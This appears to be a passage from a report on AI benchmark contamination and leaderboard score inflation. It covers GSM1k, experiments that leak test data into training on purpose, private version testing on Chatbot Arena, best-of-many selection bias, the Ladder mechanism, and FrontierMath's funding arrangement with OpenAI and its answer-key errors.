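Zhang and colleagues reported a largest drop of 13 percentage points in the first version of their paper and 8 in the later one. The abstract in the NeurIPS conference proceedings also gives 8, so that is the figure to use, although *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) still cites 13. Part of the change may come from a higher limit on answer length. For the later version, Zhang and colleagues let models write up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the default limit of 256 had cut some models off before they reached an answer.

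Chance can't explain a drop of 8 points, because the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a model that gets about 80% right. But a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could easily be luck, so the pattern across whole model families is better evidence than any one score.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8k's own problems. The models more likely to do so tended to have larger drops (Spearman's $r^2$ = 0.36). This suggests memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained, and they doubted that contamination was the only cause. A developer that keeps whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8k will also get a score that overstates the model's ability, even if no questions have leaked.

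The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues preferred the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models whose scores fell could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

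GSM1k is also an early example of a test set whose custodian set a rule for releasing it. Scale promised to publish the questions in June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models of separate origin reached 95%. But to test closed models, Scale had to send the questions to their developers' servers. It said it believed developers typically don't train on such data, and it kept a few finished problems out of the test in case they did.

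### Adding known amounts of test data to training

GSM1k could show that some models had a gap, but not how much leaked material it takes to produce one. Measuring that requires leaking the questions on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into their training text. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and they trained a separate one for each combination of size and number of copies.

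With up to 10 copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training text. For the smallest model, the share was about 20%.

The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them, but not both. Either change eliminated the gains. No model in the reported results solved more than 0.04% of the altered problems, however many copies of the originals it had been trained on. The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

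Even a single copy had an effect that the scores didn't show. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. They estimated the lowest loss on the test solutions that clean training could reach, even with unlimited computing. Almost all the models that had been trained on a single copy went below it. The estimate extends a fitted curve far beyond the data, so it may not hold for truly unlimited computing. But the result suggests that a developer with access to a model's internal probabilities can detect a leak long before an outsider would notice anything in the answers.

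Some ordinary choices in training and testing weaken the effect:

- More training on fresh text dilutes the leaked copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated an earlier experiment with seven benchmarks, likewise found that models forget leaked answers as training continues. At the highest dose, 144 repetitions, a significant effect remained.
- Practice on MATH's official training problems improved the models' loss on the test if they had seen fewer than 10 copies of it and worsened it if they had seen more, apparently because the practice overwrote the memorised solutions.
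- Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, hurt the contaminated models most. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. A recited solution fails once the model strays from the text, and a long one gives it more chances to stray.

A custodian could use the last effect as a cheap check by running a model at two temperatures and looking for an unusual fall.

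These experiments are the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but the models are tiny by current standards. Without the leak, they could solve almost none of the problems, so they could score only from memory. A frontier model can solve many of the problems without a leak, and the experiments can't show how memory and ability combine in such a model. The threshold of 100 copies shouldn't be applied to frontier models either, since larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

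*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, a 2025 study, is closer to the case of a capable model. Researchers further trained existing models on the test questions themselves. Intensive training raised six models' scores by 3.3 to 54.7 points on GSM8k and by 4.9 to 18.8 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models' handling of ordinary text hardly changed, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

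### Whether newer models still show a gap

Several recent checks have found little or no gap between scores on old and new questions. *mmJEE-Eval* uses questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes, which has new questions every year. Its 2025 paper compares scores on the 2019–2024 exams with scores on the May 2025 exam. GPT-5 fell by 5.3 points, o3 by 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.3, while open models held steady or rose slightly. With only 190 new questions, the standard error is around 3 points, so none of these drops is clearly larger than chance would produce.

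*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested for contamination by replacing the names and concepts in a public logic test, for instance turning "animal" into "angel". It found no significant contamination in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score without special prompting rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. It also found none in Phi-4, a descendant of the Phi models that did badly on GSM1k. The smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the new version.

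*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), by contrast, estimates contamination on a tax-law benchmark and finds more of it in newer models. It estimates about 90% contamination for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on one of the tasks (94.9% against 85.7%), but it is a stronger model in general, so contamination may not be the reason.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of 20 models on public coding tasks and matched counterparts, in which some scores were up to 16 points higher on the public tasks. It recommends that any evaluator commission such a comparison and run both sets several times, because a single run of each can produce a gap by chance.

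The largest effect comes from forecasting, where a model can "predict" an event that happened before its training ended by drawing on news coverage rather than a leaked answer key. When *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) removed such questions, the lead of commercial cloud models over locally run models shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%.

Together, these results may simply reflect how hard each test was. A model that would score 95% unaided can gain at most 5 points from seeing the answers, so exposure matters little on easy tests. It matters much more on hard tests, and most sealed test sets are hard. The results therefore don't support a general claim that exposure no longer affects frontier models.

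### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, seems at first to avoid the problem of exposure. It has no fixed list of questions. A visitor types in a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\pi$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

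The published score is a rescaled logarithm of $\pi$. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies entered many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, saw the scores, and made only one version public. In tests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all entered shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the one public model that followed Meta's 27 private ones debuted in second place.

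Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about its treatment. They disclosed these ties, which are a reason to look carefully at their estimates, but Arena hasn't denied that companies test many versions in private.

The second-place model also differed from the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry and promised to tighten its rules.

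Singh and colleagues also found that companies can train on the prompts Arena sends to their servers. A company collects more prompts when it enters more versions and Arena selects them more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Earlier prompts are useful because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

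To test how much training on Arena data helps, researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another AI model as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
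| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the prompts more than doubled the model's win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, but didn't improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and so can't stand in for the real leaderboard. The two ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that was measured before anyone trained a model to do well on one of them. The experiment shows that training on the prompts leads a model to give answers that an AI judge rates more highly, but it's uncertain how far human voters would agree.

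### The best of 27 equally good models

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally good, and a custodian tests each of them on questions that nobody has leaked. The scores will still differ by luck. If the developer publishes the highest, its expected excess over the true level is

$$E_k=\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score, $k$ is the number of versions, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. For $k=27$ the integral is 2.00, so the published score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

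The table converts this into points for two kinds of test. The first has 1,000 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%, so the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The second is an Arena-style contest with 1,000 votes for each version and a standard error of about 11 Arena points.

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on the 1,000-question test | Excess in Arena points |
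|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.9 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 28 |

Testing ten versions privately inflates a score by three-quarters as much as testing 27, so a custodian who allows ten private tests instead of 27 removes only a quarter of the inflation.

The calculation assumes that luck affects each version's score independently. That is roughly true on Arena, where different visitors vote on each version, but not on a fixed test, where versions of one model tend to fail the same questions. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found correlations of 0.46 or 0.92 in one family of models, depending on whether they treated individual questions or whole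 subjects as the random sample. The excess for 27 versions would then be about 1.5 or 0.6 standard errors instead of 2.

Yang and Chen calculated how large a lead must be to be convincing when a developer has tested several versions of a model. In their examples, 27 related versions required the same threshold as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Only the developer knows how many versions it tried and how similar they were, so an outsider can't apply the right correction. Yang and Chen therefore also calculated how many versions a developer could have tested in private before a given lead stopped being convincing. On one older leaderboard, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested anything in private.

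Real versions differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better model. Suppose the true differences between the 27 versions and the errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 11 Arena points. The winner will score about 31 points above the family's average, but half of that lead is luck, so the developer has found a better model and overstated how good it is.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

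In its response, Arena denied that it had a secret policy or favoured large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025. According to The Decoder, Arena also stressed that it ranks only the model a company finally releases. Willison found this disappointing because it doesn't address the problem that a company can see the scores before choosing which model to release, and so can choose which score Arena publishes.

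The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 private versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures can't be right under the same assumptions, since testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain. Arena pointed out that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula for equally good versions gives about 14, so Arena's figure is more believable as the gain from luck alone.

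Singh and colleagues had also entered two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But developers exploit this noise when they enter many versions, so Arena concedes how the practice raises scores and disputes only the size of the effect.

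Arena argues more convincingly that new votes correct the error. Luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to later ones, so a lucky winner's score should fall after its release. How far it falls depends on whether the early votes still count. Arena used to list a model after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. At that point, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would have a score about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve the excess if Arena pooled them with the old ones, and remove it if Arena counted only the new ones.

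Arena promised to label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. By April 2026, its rules applied a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release, but didn't specify a number of votes (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A company that wants a model listed early must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the entry if the released model differs, a rule that would have covered Meta's customised entry.

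Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows the main practice of testing multiple versions of a model, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity. Developers see the results privately and can withdraw a version before its test is finished, whereas nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from these private tests.

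Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, with a public cap on how many versions a developer could test at a time, for example three, and permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score seems more useful than the cap. A reader who knows that a model was the best of 27 versions can discount its score, and a developer that has to publish the 26 lower scores has less reason to run the tests.

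### The Ladder

A custodian can limit what a developer learns from each submission instead of limiting how often it submits. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for this, designed with Kaggle in mind. Kaggle is a website that runs prediction contests in which teams submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time.

Their attack on such a website shows that detailed feedback is dangerous because each score reveals a little about the hidden answer key. An attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set gets about half right, some slightly more by luck. The attacker keeps the sets that scored above 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among them. The combined set will get roughly 61% of these questions right. On any other questions, the attacker will still get about 50%, because the method uses no knowledge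 of the subject.

The Ladder gives back less. The custodian chooses a margin before the first submission and then does the following:

1. Score the new submission on the sealed test, but don't reveal the score.
2. Compare it with the best score reported so far. The first submission has nothing to beat.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it as the new best.
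4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a margin of one point, five submissions might go like this.

| Submission | Actual score | Needed for a new report | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | anything | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | above 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | above 71 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | above 71 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | above 72 | 71 |

The developer can't tell that its second version beat its first, or that the third was worse, so it can't build on small gains that came from luck.

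Blum and Hardt proved a limit on how wrong the reported best can be. They state it in terms of error rates, where lower is better. Let $R_D(f_i)$ be the true error rate of submission $i$ on all questions of that kind, and $R_t$ the rate the custodian reports after $t$ submissions. The quantity they control is the worst mismatch at any point in $k$ submissions:

$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\left|\min_{1\le i\le t}R_D(f_i)-R_t\right|$$

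With $n$ test questions, $k$ submissions and a suitable margin, the error is very likely to be at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. If the custodian reports every score precisely, an attacker can raise the error to order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the second figure by 10 and barely changes the first.

The proof works by counting the possible sequences of replies. With a margin of one point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, however often the developer submits. Every other reply repeats the last one and gives the developer almost no information. This limits the number of possible sequences, and therefore the number of submissions the developer could have tailored to the replies. A large enough test will give accurate scores for all of those submissions at once.

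The test set must be very large for the Ladder's guarantee to be useful. With 27 submissions and 1,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error will stay within about 30 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Even with a million questions, the limit would be about 3 points. The formula covers the worst an ingenious attacker could do, and the Ladder did much better in their experiments. Under the random-answer attack on 4,000 questions, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck alone would produce.

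Those experiments used a version of the Ladder that calculates the required margin from the submissions. A new submission must beat the previous best by one standard error, based on how much their results differ from question to question. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because the theorem doesn't cover it. They also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions and got nearly the same ranking as the website had. Little overfitting had happened in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm in an honest contest, but not that it helps.

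For a sealed AI test, the Ladder's guarantee holds only if the questions are a random sample of the kind people care about and the first submission doesn't depend on them. If a model has trained on the questions, the guarantee fails before the first score comes back. The developer also has to learn its results only from the custodian, which is hard to ensure when the test runs on the developer's own servers.

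The simplest form of the Ladder also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts require about ten times as many questions. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter variant that avoids this assumption by running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard. On Arena, where each private version has its own anonymous label, the custodian would have to count all of a company's labels as one account.

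The Ladder also doesn't remove the luck in picking the best of 27. Blum and Hardt proved that no method of reporting can push the error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if the developer chooses all its submissions before seeing any scores. Removing that luck requires testing the winner again on new questions.

### What a custodian can do about each problem

Keeping the questions secret prevents exposure, but a developer can still test 27 versions and publish only the best result. The excess in the best-of-27 calculation arises even on a perfectly sealed test. Limits on submissions and feedback address this problem, much as stopping boundaries address repeated looks at a trial. However, these limits don't help when a model has memorised the answers, because it needs only one attempt.

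A custodian therefore needs both to keep the questions secret and to limit private testing. The limits are easier to neglect because allowing another private test looks like good service rather than a breach. The simplest arrangement is to let developers practise on one set of sealed questions, with coarse feedback and a public count of attempts. The custodian then runs the version they choose once on a second set that they have never submitted to, and publishes that score even though it will usually be lower than the practice scores.

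## FrontierMath: a test set paid for by one of the developers tested

FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Its custodian, Epoch AI, is separate from any developer. But OpenAI paid for the problems, and its contract gave it most of the questions and answers, which a custodian would normally withhold. With them, OpenAI could test its own models in private as often as it liked. Epoch later held some material back from OpenAI, which allows a rough check on whether the access raised the scores of OpenAI's models.

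### What OpenAI commissioned

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, when the best models had nearly perfect scores on older tests such as GSM8k. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and the leading models of the time solved less than 2% of it, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The Fields medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and thought it might be several years before AI could solve them.

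The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet. In July 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research problems. For most of these, a professor or postdoctoral researcher spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into one question.

Grading is automatic. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. The grader checks only this answer, so a model that guesses correctly gets the same credit as one that proves its answer.

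Epoch AI set out the terms of its deal with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems. It received the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that were to be held out. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

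### How the arrangement came out

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. For about six weeks, readers could not know that a company whose models were tested on FrontierMath had paid for it. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

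That came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. Besiroglu added that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

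The contract doesn't fully excuse Epoch. Epoch later said that it had been free to tell the mathematicians an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had told only some of them. The mathematicians' complaint is valid whether or not OpenAI misused anything, because they had promised to keep their problems confidential and some might have refused to take part if they had known who would receive the problems.

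Besiroglu also described the held-out subset as if it already existed and OpenAI had never seen it. Epoch AI said in a fuller statement that it was still finalising the subset, and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score of over 25%, nobody outside the company had checked it on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed the score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

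Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangement with Epoch and to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly, or used them to generate similar ones. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training when the article appeared, but Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

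McAleese's denial covers more than the verbal agreement did. A company can keep a promise not to train on a test and still use it to choose between experimental versions of a model. As on Chatbot Arena, this would inflate the score. It would also help the company build better models, and some contributors didn't want to help with that. If McAleese's statement is accurate, neither happened with o1 or o3. But the statement doesn't cover later models, and outsiders can't check it. Some critics told Epoch to get the promise in writing, and one contributor replied that this would be little comfort, since no one could tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

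o3's falling scores are also poor evidence for or against misuse, because OpenAI and Epoch tested the model differently. An Epoch commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that OpenAI had announced two very different scores for both o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible innocent reasons why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing, and it used an earlier version of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch used one with 290.

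### Who saw what in 2026

By 2026, Epoch had published 10 of the 300 original problems and 2 of the 50 Tier 4 problems as samples. The table shows what OpenAI had from the remaining problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Part of the test | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
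| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The terms for Tier 4 suit a custodian better than those for Tiers 1–3. Epoch withheld two-fifths of the Tier 4 solutions from OpenAI, along with the questions they answer. In Tiers 1–3, it withheld less than a fifth of the solutions and none of the questions. OpenAI could therefore have paid mathematicians to solve the 53 questions whose solutions it lacked, though a typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days.

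No other developer had this access, but even the 20 held-out questions have passed through several companies' servers during testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one occasion when staff entered the problems into the ordinary web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI because the companies' three new models were not yet available through an API. The staff graded the answers by hand. The models could also search the web, which Epoch allows.

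Epoch was more careful with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. It ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks, citing data security. So many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3.

According to Epoch AI's notes on the old version, xAI also paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept editorial control and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. xAI bought an evaluation, though, and didn't receive the problems.

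### GPT-5.4 Pro on the held-out problems

If access to solutions had helped OpenAI, its models should do better on the problems it had solutions for than on the others. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it tested before release. The table shows counts calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

| Part of the test | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them out | Difference (points) |
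|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) | +10 |
| Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) | −30 |

Epoch reported that neither difference was statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction a sceptic would expect, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +25 points.

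In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never been given. With so few problems, an exact test is more reliable than the usual approximation. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. Suppose that holding a problem out made no difference to whether the model solved it. Then the 18 solved problems are like a random draw from the 48, and the chance that exactly $x$ of them are among the 20 held-out ones is

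$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{28}{18-x}}{\binom{48}{18}}$$

By chance, an average of 7.5 of the solved problems would be held-out ones. The actual number was 11, and the chance of 11 or more is 3.5%. The chance of a result at least as unlikely in the other direction, 4 or fewer, is 3.3%, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. This is close to significance, but it would be evidence that OpenAI's access had hurt its model, which nobody believes.

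A more likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 happen to be easier. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI found that five of the eight problems the model solved in two attempts were held out, although held-out problems made up only 42% of the tier. This is weak evidence, because five out of eight could easily be due to chance and the newer model probably solved many of the same problems.

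If the held-out problems in Tier 4 are easier, those in Tiers 1–3 could be harder, and this alone might explain the 10-point gap. Epoch could check by comparing scores on the held-out problems and the rest for a model whose developer never had the solutions, such as one of Google's. If Google's model also does 10 points worse on the 53 held-out problems, those problems are harder. If it does equally well on both sets, OpenAI should explain the gap in its own model's scores. Epoch's announcement gives separate scores for the two sets only for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch already has the results for a rival model, so the comparison would take almost no work, and it ought to publish one with every new OpenAI score.

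### How large a gap the held-out subset could detect

To have an 80% chance of being significant at the usual 5% level, a gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a model that solves around half of Tiers 1–3, that is

$$2.8\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times\left(\frac{1}{237}+\frac{1}{53}\right)}\approx 0.21$$

or 21 percentage points. If access had truly raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by 10 points on the 237 problems, this comparison would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. In Tier 4 the gap would have to be about 40 points.

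Even if Epoch had held out the solutions to half of the 290 problems, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would still have been 16 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take nearly 800 problems, split evenly, and some of these problems take mathematicians weeks to write. A custodian of a small, expensive test can't count on this kind of comparison to catch moderate misuse in a single model, which is a reason to keep the developer from seeing the material.

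The comparison does rule out the crudest form of cheating. A model that had memorised OpenAI's 237 solutions would have got nearly all of those problems right, but GPT-5.4 Pro missed almost half. It missed three-quarters of the 28 Tier 4 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, so if OpenAI did use its access, it gained very little.

Epoch's headline score for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 was 50%, and OpenAI had solutions to four-fifths of the problems used. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can use the score of 42% on the held-out problems instead, but there are only 53 of them, so the standard error is about 7 points, compared with 3 for the full set.

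### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

All these scores come from the first version of the test, a large part of which was wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, when Epoch released the test, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a mistake in the answer key or grading script. Epoch planned to collect errors as they turned up and correct the test periodically.

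In January 2026 Epoch fixed two flawed problems in Tier 4. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch regraded old answers, only five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had a correct one. The other had a mistake in the question. Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each of the tier's 48 problems is worth about 2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both, so they account for about 4 points of its score.

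The extent of the errors became clear only that spring. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while running the test. Epoch then began its own audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed each one. On 11 May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably right.

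Epoch released version 2 on 12 June 2026. The table follows the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Part of the test | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the original 350 problems, 147 (42%) were corrected or removed. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so the original estimate of 7% is most fairly compared with the third of problems flagged for fatal errors. Even by that measure, the estimate was too low by a factor of four or five.

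### Whether secrecy delayed the discovery

Secrecy probably delayed the correction of FrontierMath's errors. Thousands of people use a popular public benchmark, and some of them report answers that look wrong. For most of FrontierMath, only Epoch's staff, OpenAI, and the mathematicians who wrote or reviewed a given problem could do that. The corrected version came 19 months after the first announcement, and OpenAI, the only outside company with the answer key, was apparently the first to notice how common the errors were.

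Publication wouldn't have been enough, however. One of the ten public sample problems from Tiers 1–3 had a wording error that Epoch AI didn't fix until January 2026, although the public set was dated February 2025. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but Epoch had been comparing their answer with the answer to the question the author meant to ask. Few people can solve such problems, and fewer will spend a day checking one without pay.

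The errors were also hard to spot while models were weak. When a model fails 98% of a test, one more failure doesn't suggest that the answer key is wrong. But if several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should recheck it. By 2026, models were also good enough to search for errors themselves, which made it practical to check all 350 problems. An audit in 2024 would have needed a second mathematician to work through every problem by hand. Epoch could have paid for more of that checking, but it would have made the test much more expensive.

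The best argument for letting a developer see a test is that OpenAI helped find the errors in this one. OpenAI had a reason to look, since a wrong answer key lowers a strong model's score, but it had much less reason to report mistakes that helped its models. An independent reviewer could have done the same job and would have had no reason to favor any model. However, Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show such a reviewer the 300 core problems.

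Using commercial models for the audit also reduces secrecy, because the model has to be given each answer it checks. If Epoch ran the held-out problems through GPT-5.5 for this check, it sent their solutions to a server that OpenAI controls or licenses. A custodian could avoid this by using open-weight models on its own machines, but the check would be weaker.

The errors also offer a better test for leaked solutions than the held-out comparison. A model that has trained on a faulty key might repeat its wrong answer, which a model that works the problem out for itself will rarely reach. Epoch could search its version 1 records for cases where a model gave the key's wrong answer, and compare OpenAI's models with others on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Even a few matches would be hard to explain without a leak, whereas a 10-point gap in scores has several innocent explanations.

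### How the corrections changed scores and rankings

Errors in an answer key limit how high a score can go. If a third of the answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician would get about 67%. While GPT-5 was still a leading model, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, even with many more attempts. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that limit.

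Errors in the answer keys also narrow the gaps between the leading models. Suppose one model can solve 90% of the problems with correct keys and another can solve 75%. If a third of all the keys are wrong, the models will score about 60% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. The better model loses more points because more of its correct answers are marked wrong. Wrong keys are less likely to reverse the order of two models, but they can when only a few problems separate them, as in Tier 4.

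The table gives some Tier 4 scores before and after the correction. The top score at launch and the three version 2 scores come from 量子位, and the rest come from Epoch's pages.

| Version | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 private problems) | Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| 1 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% |
| 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% |
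| 2 (41 private problems) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.0% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 90.2% |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% |

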